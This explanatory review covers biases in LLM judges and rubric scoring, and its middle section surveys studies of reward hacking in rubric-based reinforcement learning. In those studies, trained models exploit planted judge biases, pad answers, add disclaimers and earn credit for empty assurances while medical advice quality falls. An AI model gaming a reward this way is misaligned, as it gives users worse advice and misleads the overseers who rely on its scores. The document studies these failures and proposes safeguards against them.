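When scoring news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option in the list 31.4 per cent of the time and the first only 11.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias and chose the first option 27.8 per cent of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Yes-or-no items do not avoid the problem, since most of the judges were more biased with two or nine levels than with three or five.

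The order of the criteria also affects the scores when a judge scores several in one call. Xu and colleagues tested 60 combinations of judge and criterion and found a statistically significant effect in 58. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes this effect, but not the effect of the order of the score levels.

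An order bias may not change the winner if it affects both texts equally. Xu and colleagues tested whether the winner changed by ranking four answers to each question twice, once by their scores with the score levels in the usual order and once by their average scores over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15 to 41 per cent of questions, depending on the judge and the material. Some of these changes may have come from breaking ties, because an average of ten scores can separate answers that get the same whole number in a single reading. That would help explain why even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position, often changed its top choice.

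Averaging over several random orders made the scores of the more biased judges agree better with human ratings. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

An overall comparison has a similar weakness, because a judge may favour a text for coming first or second. Norman and colleagues showed Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge in their evaluation, every pair in both orders, and it still preferred the text in one position 69 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such preference. Both methods need a check for order effects, so these effects are not a reason to choose an overall verdict over a rubric.

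The numbers on the scale can also influence a judge. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, but left the descriptions unchanged. A judge that relied on the descriptions would reverse its numbers and make the same assessment. They also had each judge repeat the original task to allow for ordinary inconsistency.

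Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7 per cent of the time when it repeated the original task on a set of summaries. When the scale was reversed so that the lowest number meant the best summary, its scores, converted back to the original scale, matched the original ones only 80.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 was less consistent to begin with, but its agreement fell less, from 86.2 to 81.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five sets of material, and the reversal lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of the 35 comparisons. Few real rubrics give the best texts the lowest number, so the usual direction may cause less trouble, but the result shows that the judges were not relying on the descriptions alone. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from both directions, which means scoring each text twice.

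The wording of a criterion can predict a judge's verdict without any information about the text being judged. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a program to guess verdicts from the criterion alone, using tens of thousands of verdicts that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had given on medical advice from chatbots. After adjustments for one verdict being more common than the other, the program scored above 0.5 on standard measures of accuracy, and some scores exceeded 0.8. It also did better than chance with criteria for research reports.

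Some of this is harmless. A criterion that asks for an exact dose is harder to meet than one that asks for a polite tone, so a perfect judge's verdicts would also be partly predictable. To separate this from bias, Bagaria and colleagues ran two further tests:

- They had another model write one response that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs.
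- They kept the response and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8 per cent of cases for responses by one model and 32.2 per cent for responses by another.

These figures are low enough to suggest that the judge's verdicts often depended little on either the response or the criterion. Some of the failures may have come from badly constructed pairs, since a small model also wrote the altered responses and criteria. Stronger judges might do much better. Bagaria and colleagues do not claim that the wording of the criteria caused the verdicts.

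A judge may also favour texts that it wrote itself, or that a related model wrote. Lin found little sign of this self-preference in the exam study, where 16 of the 24 questions had an official answer:

| Judge | Average score for Luna's answers | Average score for Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Luna and Sonnet both scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher than Luna's, which may simply reflect their quality. Sonnet gave its own answers only 0.003 more, a difference too small to mean much, though it doesn't fit Lin's description of each model as slightly favoring the other's answers. Lin cautions that a study with one writer from each family can't separate self-preference from real differences between the models. Official answers also leave less room for a judge's own preferences than an open dispute would.

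## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

In the experiments described so far, the judges' scores had no effect on how the texts were written, so a judge's mistake mattered only where a text happened to trigger it. A writer who learns from the scores is a harder test of a judge, because the writer can discover what triggers a mistake and do it in every text. An error that affects one text in a hundred in a fixed collection could then affect most of the texts that writer produces.

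Developers now train language models on rubric scores in subjects where no program can check the answer, such as medical advice. Sometimes the score rises while the quality it is supposed to measure stops improving or gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Rubric scores as a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted sum like those in the earlier sections. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, with a negative weight for a fault, and let gₖ be 1 if an LLM judge finds that the criterion applies and 0 if not. The reward is

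R = (sum of wₖgₖ over positive weights + sum of |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative weights) / sum of all |wₖ|

An answer earns points for having the listed merits and for avoiding the listed faults, and R always lies between 0 and 1.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers with high rewards. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, typically 8 or 16. If μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation, answer i has an "advantage" of

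Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many systems also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the full objective as

maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model, original model)

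where KL measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The speed-limit example shows how misjudging one answer can misdirect training. Suppose a model writes the short, sound answer and three versions of the long, fallacious one. The judge scores them with the invented rubric from the previous section, which has weights of 1, 4, 2 and −3. In the last two columns, the judge wrongly credits one long answer with using the comparison and misses its fallacy.

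| Answer | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with one answer misjudged | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.8 | +1.73 | 0.8 | +0.65 |
| Long, version 1 | 0.3 | −0.58 | 1.0 | +1.30 |
| Long, versions 2 and 3 | 0.3 | −0.58 | 0.3 | −0.97 |

Training should have discouraged version 1, but now favours it twice as strongly as the sound answer. The model will write more answers like it, which gives the judge more chances to repeat the mistake.

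### An experiment with planted biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a model would discover a judge's bias by planting one. One judge scored each answer by its rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, which was certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. The researchers kept the rubric score separately, so they could see when the model began to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

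Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. It learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and task type. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following tasks and layout in the health questions. In both cases, they suspect the feature was too rare for the model to discover the bonus. On the instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting the bias after 116 training steps for favoured words, 301 for layout and 478 for self-praise.

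The model found a bias sooner when good answers already tended to have the favoured feature. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is a reason to worry about style. Good answers are often confident and orderly, so a model could easily find a judge's bias toward such prose.

The model trained on health questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. It had scored 42.8 before training, and a version trained without the bonus scored 47.4. Overall comparisons did not always reveal such damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the model trained on instruction-following tasks with the bonus scored 10.5, while the one trained without it scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may share some of the preferences the model had learned to exploit.

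### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied biases and errors that nobody had planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-OSS-120B or the weaker GPT-4o mini. A panel of three leading models of the time (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the trained model's answers.

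Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

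With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, most of the apparent new progress was credit that the whole panel rejected. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise on the medical questions. Training also seemed to have gone on too long, since HealthBench scores under GPT-4o mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under GPT-OSS-120B, they reached 0.316.

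The figures for the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret. Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes the estimate cautious, but the panel may still be wrong. In a comparison with human experts on other answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of its supposed mistakes may therefore be disagreements between judges that are about equally good.

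Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases of rejected credit into three types. The examples here apply the three types to the speed-limit debate.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the neighbours' figures and a conclusion from them, but the answer only mentions the figures |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning that something else may have caused the fall, and the judge infers one from a remark about the neighbours' good year |
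| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion asks for evidence that the limit reduced injuries here, and the answer explains braking distances |

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge, but both models made the different kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

The training reward did not reveal the decline under the weaker judge, because it was still at or near its highest level when training ended. The researchers found a signal that takes fewer resources to compute than the panel's score. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. In every run, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

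### Criteria that the rubric leaves out

Accurate judging did not solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and from the untrained model. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without them. Of the 432 questions without ties, 304 went to the trained model when the panel used the rubrics and to the untrained model when it did not.

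The rubric-free judges rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These rubric-free judges did not see the rubric for each question, but they still scored five general qualities before giving an overall rating, so the experiment did not compare analytic scoring with a purely holistic verdict. They also had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They scored factual correctness by the number of false claims rather than the share of claims that were false, which put long answers at a disadvantage. The judges were language models, not doctors, so their preference does not prove that the untrained model gave better advice.

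Mahmoud and colleagues think the conflict arose because the rubrics mainly listed things to include. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6 per cent was on criteria that required the judge to check for errors or other unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

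After training, the share of presence-based criteria the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, but its score on the criteria for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. Its score there rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

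The number of false claims also grew. During training, answers to a given question tended to contain more false claims when they met more presence-based criteria (a correlation of .20), but the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−.01). The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. A reader could still be worse off, since each additional false claim can do harm.

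This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not retrain the model with more weight on errors and padding. They also ran each configuration only once. As further support, they cite HealthBench, where presence-based criteria carry less of the weight (76.1 per cent) and the two kinds of judge disagreed less often. But the rubric-free rating also fell less on HealthBench, from 4.64 to 4.41. The same trained model wrote both sets of answers and never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so the rubrics' better balance cannot explain the smaller fall.

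### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) disputes this explanation and blames the weighted sum. Points gained on one criterion can offset points lost on another, so a model that can't reliably tell when to send someone to hospital can make up the lost points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after training on medical rubrics, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physicians' criteria include whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

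To test the role of the sum, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but put them into groups. A group earned its combined weight only if the answer met every criterion in it:

group score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that the speed-limit rubric groups the criterion about similar towns with the one about the fallacy. If the judge wrongly credits the long answer with using the comparison but notices the fallacy, the answer gets 0.7 under the sum and only 0.3 with the group.

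Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, and having the judge score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40 per cent. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent recovered almost nothing, which suggests that their length was a result of the problem and not its main cause.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how many points each edit gained or lost:

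| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changed each reward by about one point. By that standard, removing the key advice had practically no effect on the reward under the weighted sum, while naming an item raised it considerably. The failure clauses substantially lowered the reward for including the needless test.

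After training with ProRubric, the model scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores are higher than those from training with the weighted sum, but the second is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The weighted sum therefore accounts for part of the decline. Much of the decline remains unexplained, and missing criteria may well have contributed, as Mahmoud and colleagues propose. The failure clauses add penalties that the original rubrics lacked.

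The damage also depended on the subject. Two judges that used no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66 per cent of comparisons and the other in 94 per cent. Both almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing, and they disagreed about which model gave better science answers.

### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. They scored all answers to the same question with the same reduced rubric, so the rewards remained comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, earns a reward only on the steps that include that criterion.

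GPT-4o mini judged Qwen3 models of three sizes during training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded their answers to new questions every 20 steps. When the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained without dropout, Claude's score for its medical answers peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The table gives Claude's scores for this model.

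| Share of criteria left out | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak score in medicine and raised it by about two points in science. It mainly slowed the later decline. Even with half the criteria left out, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, but the developer would have needed a trustworthy judge to identify it.

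The medical gains are uncertain. The largest was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 26.2 with half the criteria left out and 23.2 with the full rubric. But a second run with half the criteria left out averaged only 23.1. Most of the other results come from single runs.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because a trick can still earn credit through any copy that remains. If three criteria repeat the same demand and each has a ½ chance of being left out, all three disappear together only one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit, which removes the demand half the time. This added 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most lowered the largest model's medical score to 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training.

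Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The stronger judge in this study also graded by rubrics, so the gains do not show that judges without a rubric would prefer the resulting answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes fixing defects in the rubric before training, which could be combined with dropout.

### Credit for empty assurances

Some answers earn credit for a criterion they only seem to meet. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this "Vacuous Credit".

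To measure it, they had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each of 1,000 answers that had earned credit. In one version, GPT-5.5 deleted the content a particular criterion required and left the general statements. In the other, for comparison, it kept the required content and deleted some general statements. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit for the criterion.

| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
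|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Both judges usually gave credit for content that GPT-5.5 had removed. The true rate is lower if GPT-5.5 sometimes left traces of that content, but the gap between the columns would still be surprisingly small for judges who were checking for the content itself. This is close to rhetorical sway, since general reassurance earned credit meant for substance.

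Their training method, MetaRubric, has the judge give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1. These measure whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest counts:

criterion score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

How well the answer as a whole is supported also limits the total. MetaRubric then multiplies the result by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer that scores 0.2 for concision and higher for the other two keeps 60 per cent of its reward. During training, the method also rewrites vague criteria, gives more weight to criteria the model often fails, and tests whether a small model can answer factual questions using only the response.

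Compared with ordinary rubric training, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions with known answers. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions, the gain was 2.5 to 3.2 points. For Qwen3-4B, removing the checks on content and evidence reduced that gain by 1.2 points, so they explain only part of the improvement. Every version in that test kept the factor for relevance, coherence and concision, so the experiment did not test whether penalising padding helped. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration once.

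### Penalties for errors and padding

Penalising unsupported claims but not omissions can make answers too short, because a very short answer is the safest. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that one model's answers became much shorter early in training under this kind of reward. Rewarding rubric coverage alone gave the model no incentive to support its facts. In tests on another model, only one reward improved both factual support and performance on other kinds of task. It combined a factual check, a rubric and an overall comparison with a baseline answer.

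Length penalties can keep answers from growing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers grew without limit when the researchers removed the length penalty from a rubric-based reward, but stayed at a stable length with it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that subtracting a length penalty from the reward lowered task performance at every strength tested, while multiplying the reward by a length factor did not.

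The failed attempt to repair medical advice by shortening it suggests that a stable length does not guarantee a better answer. Mahmoud and colleagues list adding specific negative criteria and changing the balance of weights as future experiments. ProRubric's failure clauses come closest to such a test, but they were introduced alongside rewritten and regrouped criteria, so their separate effect on the trained model is unclear.

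## What can an overall verdict detect that separate criteria miss?

When the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers, they were penalising errors and padding that the rubrics hardly covered. Supporters of overall verdicts argue more generally that any list of criteria leaves out something that makes a text good or bad, and that a judge who considers the whole text can notice it. *Judges views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* cites Hamp-Lyons (1990), who described holistic marking as based on the view that writing has qualities "greater than the sum of the text's countable elements" and that only carefully chosen and trained readers can recognise them.

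### Sadler's argument

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, develops this view into a detailed case against rubrics. He considers university work that has no single right answer, such as essays and projects. He argues that even markers who never made a mistake would give many of these works a different grade if they used separate criteria instead of an overall judgement. If he is right, better training could not remove the problem, because it lies in the method.

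An overall verdict can take account of qualities that a rubric omits, since a rubric lists only some of the qualities that could matter. Published essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler cites a collection of more than 50, drawn from published lists, that was still incomplete. A marker may discover halfway through an essay that its most important quality is not on the rubric. If the marker has told students that only the listed criteria count, they must either ignore that quality or quietly adjust the other scores to include it. Some qualities may never be listed, because experienced judges can recognise them but can't put them into words.

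Separate scores can also miss how criteria interact. For example, a confident conclusion is a merit when the evidence is strong and a fault when it is weak. If a rubric adds a score for confidence to a score for evidence, confidence raises the total equally in both cases. Six criteria can interact in 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and a simple sum includes none of them. Sadler doesn't think more criteria would help, because the more finely a rubric divides a work, the harder it is to restore whatever held the work together.

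He proposes a strict test for any set of criteria. Nobody should be able to find or write an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a poor work that is strong on all of them. A rubric with criteria for clarity, organisation, factual accuracy and detail would fail the second half of this test, because the long speed-limit answer is strong on all four and still unsound. Adding a criterion for valid reasoning would mark that answer down, but someone could then look for a poor answer with a different fault.

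Sadler also doubts that markers use rubrics as intended. They form an impression of the whole work as they read, and if the criterion scores add up to a grade they disagree with, they often change the scores. He quotes a 1963 description of inexperienced assessors who chose the total first and then divided the points among the categories. A rubric used this way does not protect against rhetoric, because the marker's overall impression has already determined the score.

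### Replies to Sadler

Sadler developed these observations in conversations with academics, and he doesn't report how often the problems occur. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 27 publications and found that the evidence behind most criticisms of rubrics was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* adds that most of the remaining criticisms no longer apply if teachers use rubrics for feedback rather than final grades. That defence offers little help to a debate judge, who has to deliver a final verdict.

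Another objection is that the faults of rubrics don't prove the merits of overall marks. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) argues that supporters of overall marks have never shown that these marks measure quality better, and that a single mark can hide differences in how markers apply criteria. The study used 3,436 marks for essay questions in a British university department's exams. Markers judged each answer on several criteria and also decided an overall mark, with no formula connecting the two. The researchers estimated how much each criterion contributed to the overall marks and found that the most important criteria were not those staff had expected.

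This finding suggests that people who give overall verdicts may not know what is influencing them. However, the analysis suggested that some criteria mattered more at certain levels of achievement than at others, which fits Sadler's claim that a simple sum misrepresents expert judgement.

Nagl argues that rubrics in legal exams let other people check the standard, how the examiner applied it and the final decision. Examiners without a shared scheme can disagree widely. In one study, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam, using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale.

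German examination law nevertheless supports part of Sadler's case. Examiners must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it departs from the model answer. A rubric can allow for alternatives that its writer foresaw. Nagl proposes that an automatic grader should flag unforeseen solutions for the examiner, but he found no studies that had tested graders on them.

Sadler himself accepts that traditional overall marking has serious weaknesses. A run of excellent essays can lower the mark for the mediocre one that follows, and markers can be influenced by what they know about a student or become gradually harsher or more lenient as they work through many scripts. He expects some of these problems to affect criterion scores too. He concludes only that overall judgement deserves further study.

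His argument shows that an overall verdict can reflect qualities a rubric omits, but not that judges respond to the right ones. The unlisted quality that wins a judge over may be an original insight or an attractive voice, and the judge may be unable to tell which.

### When good parts make a weak whole

A simple calculation shows how accurate scores for the parts of an argument can mislead. Suppose that an argument has three steps, that its conclusion depends on all three, and that each step has an 80 per cent chance of being right. A judge who scores each step accurately gives 80 out of 100 three times, for an average of 80. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all three are right is

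0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51 per cent. The table compares this argument with some others.

| Argument | Chance that each step is right | Average | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Three equally strong steps | 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Three steps, one of them weak | 100%, 100%, 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Four steps | 80%, 80%, 80%, 90% | 82.5% | 46% |

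The one-step argument has the lowest average but gives its conclusion the most support. Adding a fourth step to the three-step argument raises its average but makes its conclusion less secure. An average can therefore rise as an argument gets longer, even though each added step is another place where the argument can go wrong.

The 51 per cent figure assumes that the steps are independent. If they are always either all right or all wrong, the chance that all three are right is 80 per cent, and if no two are ever wrong together, it is only 40 per cent. The conclusion may also be true for reasons the argument doesn't mention, so the calculation measures how much support this argument provides, not how likely the conclusion is overall.

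Averaging can also make a case look too weak. If a debater gives three independent reasons, each sufficient on its own and each with a 40 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, but the average score is still 40. To combine the scores properly, the judge has to know whether the argument is a chain or a set of separate reasons.

This is an objection to averaging more than to criteria. A rubric could multiply the scores for steps in a chain, or reject the argument if any step scores too low. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that score each step of a model's reasoning, partly to catch correct answers reached by faulty logic. But they define a good rubric as a set of independent units, and the steps of an argument depend on one another.

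If an exam candidate makes one mistake early on and then reasons correctly from it, the later steps will all differ from the model answer. An examiner who only checked each step against the model answer would penalise the same mistake repeatedly, which German law forbids.

A judge who gives an overall verdict can see that a conclusion depends on every step, but often fails to take this into account. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things are all true, and three plausible steps in a fluent speech can easily feel like a strong case.

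### Why rebuttals are hard to score alone

A rebuttal that is decisive against one opponent can be irrelevant against another, so no score given to one side alone can fully measure its value.

Suppose that debaters discuss whether lower speed limits prevent injuries. There are two possible arguments in favour and two possible replies:

| | Argument | Reply that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Injuries fell in this town after it lowered the limit (A) | The year before had an unusually icy winter, so injuries would have fallen anyway (a) |
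| Second pair | Injuries fell in three other cities that lowered their limits (B) | Those cities also rebuilt their most dangerous junctions (b) |

The icy winter doesn't explain what happened in the other cities, and their junctions don't explain what happened in the town. A reply should therefore win against the argument in its own row and lose against the other one. Now suppose that a judge scores each speech alone and the higher score wins. To get all four possible debates right, the scores would have to satisfy

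a > A, A > b, b > B and B > a.

Together, these conditions require *a* to be greater than itself, which is impossible. Adding criteria would not help as long as the judge scores each speech without considering the other and adds up the results.

A judge who scores a reply without seeing the opposing argument may have little basis for telling a relevant reply from an irrelevant one if both are equally clear and well organised. A rubric can avoid this problem by including a criterion such as "answers the opponent's main point", which requires the judge to read both speeches. Separate criteria can therefore be used to judge rebuttals, as long as the judge doesn't score each side in isolation.

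### Splitting an answer into claims

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* compares LLM judges and provides some experimental evidence about judging answers in parts or as a whole. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported.

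The "atomic" judge split the candidate answer into individual claims and checked each against the reference. The "holistic" judge had instructions not to split the answer, but it also had a rubric, so the experiment did not compare scoring by criteria with a verdict given without them. Another design split the reference instead and checked whether the candidate answer covered each part.

The table shows how often each judge gave the intended verdict on 400 answers based on ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts.

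| Judge | Candidate divided into claims | Holistic, with a rubric | Reference divided into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.75% | 85.00% | 97.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50% | 81.00% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50% | 72.00% | 93.25% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00% | 69.75% | 86.75% |

The holistic judge was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than the judge that split the candidate answer into claims, and the difference came from the partly supported answers. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 per cent of those answers when it split up the candidate. One candidate, for example, correctly gave the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but left out its passage by Congress, which the reference also covered. Checking each claim in the answer would not reveal the omission, because all of them were true.

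This is good evidence that checking a text part by part can miss an omission. But the most accurate design also checked parts, which it took from the reference answer, and it beat the holistic judge by 12.5 to 21.25 points. Accuracy depended on whether the judge had a list of what to look for. In an open debate, nobody has a complete reference answer from which to make that list.

Checking the candidate answer one claim at a time worked better on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference. It was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than the holistic judge, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models. This method seems better suited to finding false claims than to noticing omissions.

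The holistic judge's advantage on ASQA also depends on what counts as a correct verdict. The researcher relabelled 60 answers from the study's three collections, accepting some incomplete answers as fully supported. Under these labels, dividing up the candidate answer gave one or two more correct verdicts than holistic judging for every model tested. One person labelled this small set, so the result mainly shows that the ranking of the methods can change with the standard.

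The atomic judge was at a disadvantage because its original instructions, unlike the holistic judge's rubric, didn't mention completeness. In a test on 50 ASQA answers, Opus still scored lower with atomic instructions that did mention it (78 per cent) than with three versions of the holistic prompt (88 to 94 per cent).

A small test of padding found no clear advantage for either method. Adding a sentence of filler to the 50 ASQA answers changed 2 to 6 per cent of verdicts when the judge split each answer into parts and 4 to 10 per cent when it judged the answer as a whole. On 40 TruthfulQA answers, filler changed 2.5 per cent of verdicts when the judge split the answers and none when it judged them whole. The filler's wording made clear that it was stylistic, so this was a much weaker test than a persuasive rewrite would be.

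### Comparative judgement

Comparative judgement is the most developed way of turning overall verdicts into a measurement. As *Comparative judgement in education research* describes it, an assessor sees two pieces of work and decides only which has more of a stated quality, for example which is "the better writing". Several assessors make many such decisions, and a statistical model turns them into a score for each piece.

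The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends on the difference between their scores. If the texts have scores qₐ and q_b, then

chance that the first text wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(qₐ − q_b))

The model finds the scores that best fit all the decisions. When two texts have equal scores, each wins half the time. A text with a lead of 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 2 wins 88 per cent.

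This method removes differences in severity between assessors, because they don't give marks. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, cite an analysis of 49 assessments in which each text needed an average of 12 comparisons for a reliability of .70 and 17 for .80. They also cite research showing that judging a text in a comparison takes less than a fifth as long as marking it alone. At that speed, 17 comparisons could take up to 3.4 times as long as giving one mark.

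Bouwer and colleagues studied 183 descriptions of a school that Belgian primary pupils wrote for an imaginary alien. Twelve university students, half of them trained beforehand, compared the texts two at a time, and two others scored each text against five examples of increasing quality. All the students had a list of qualities to bear in mind, such as idea development and sentence structure, but gave only an overall judgement. The two methods produced highly consistent results.

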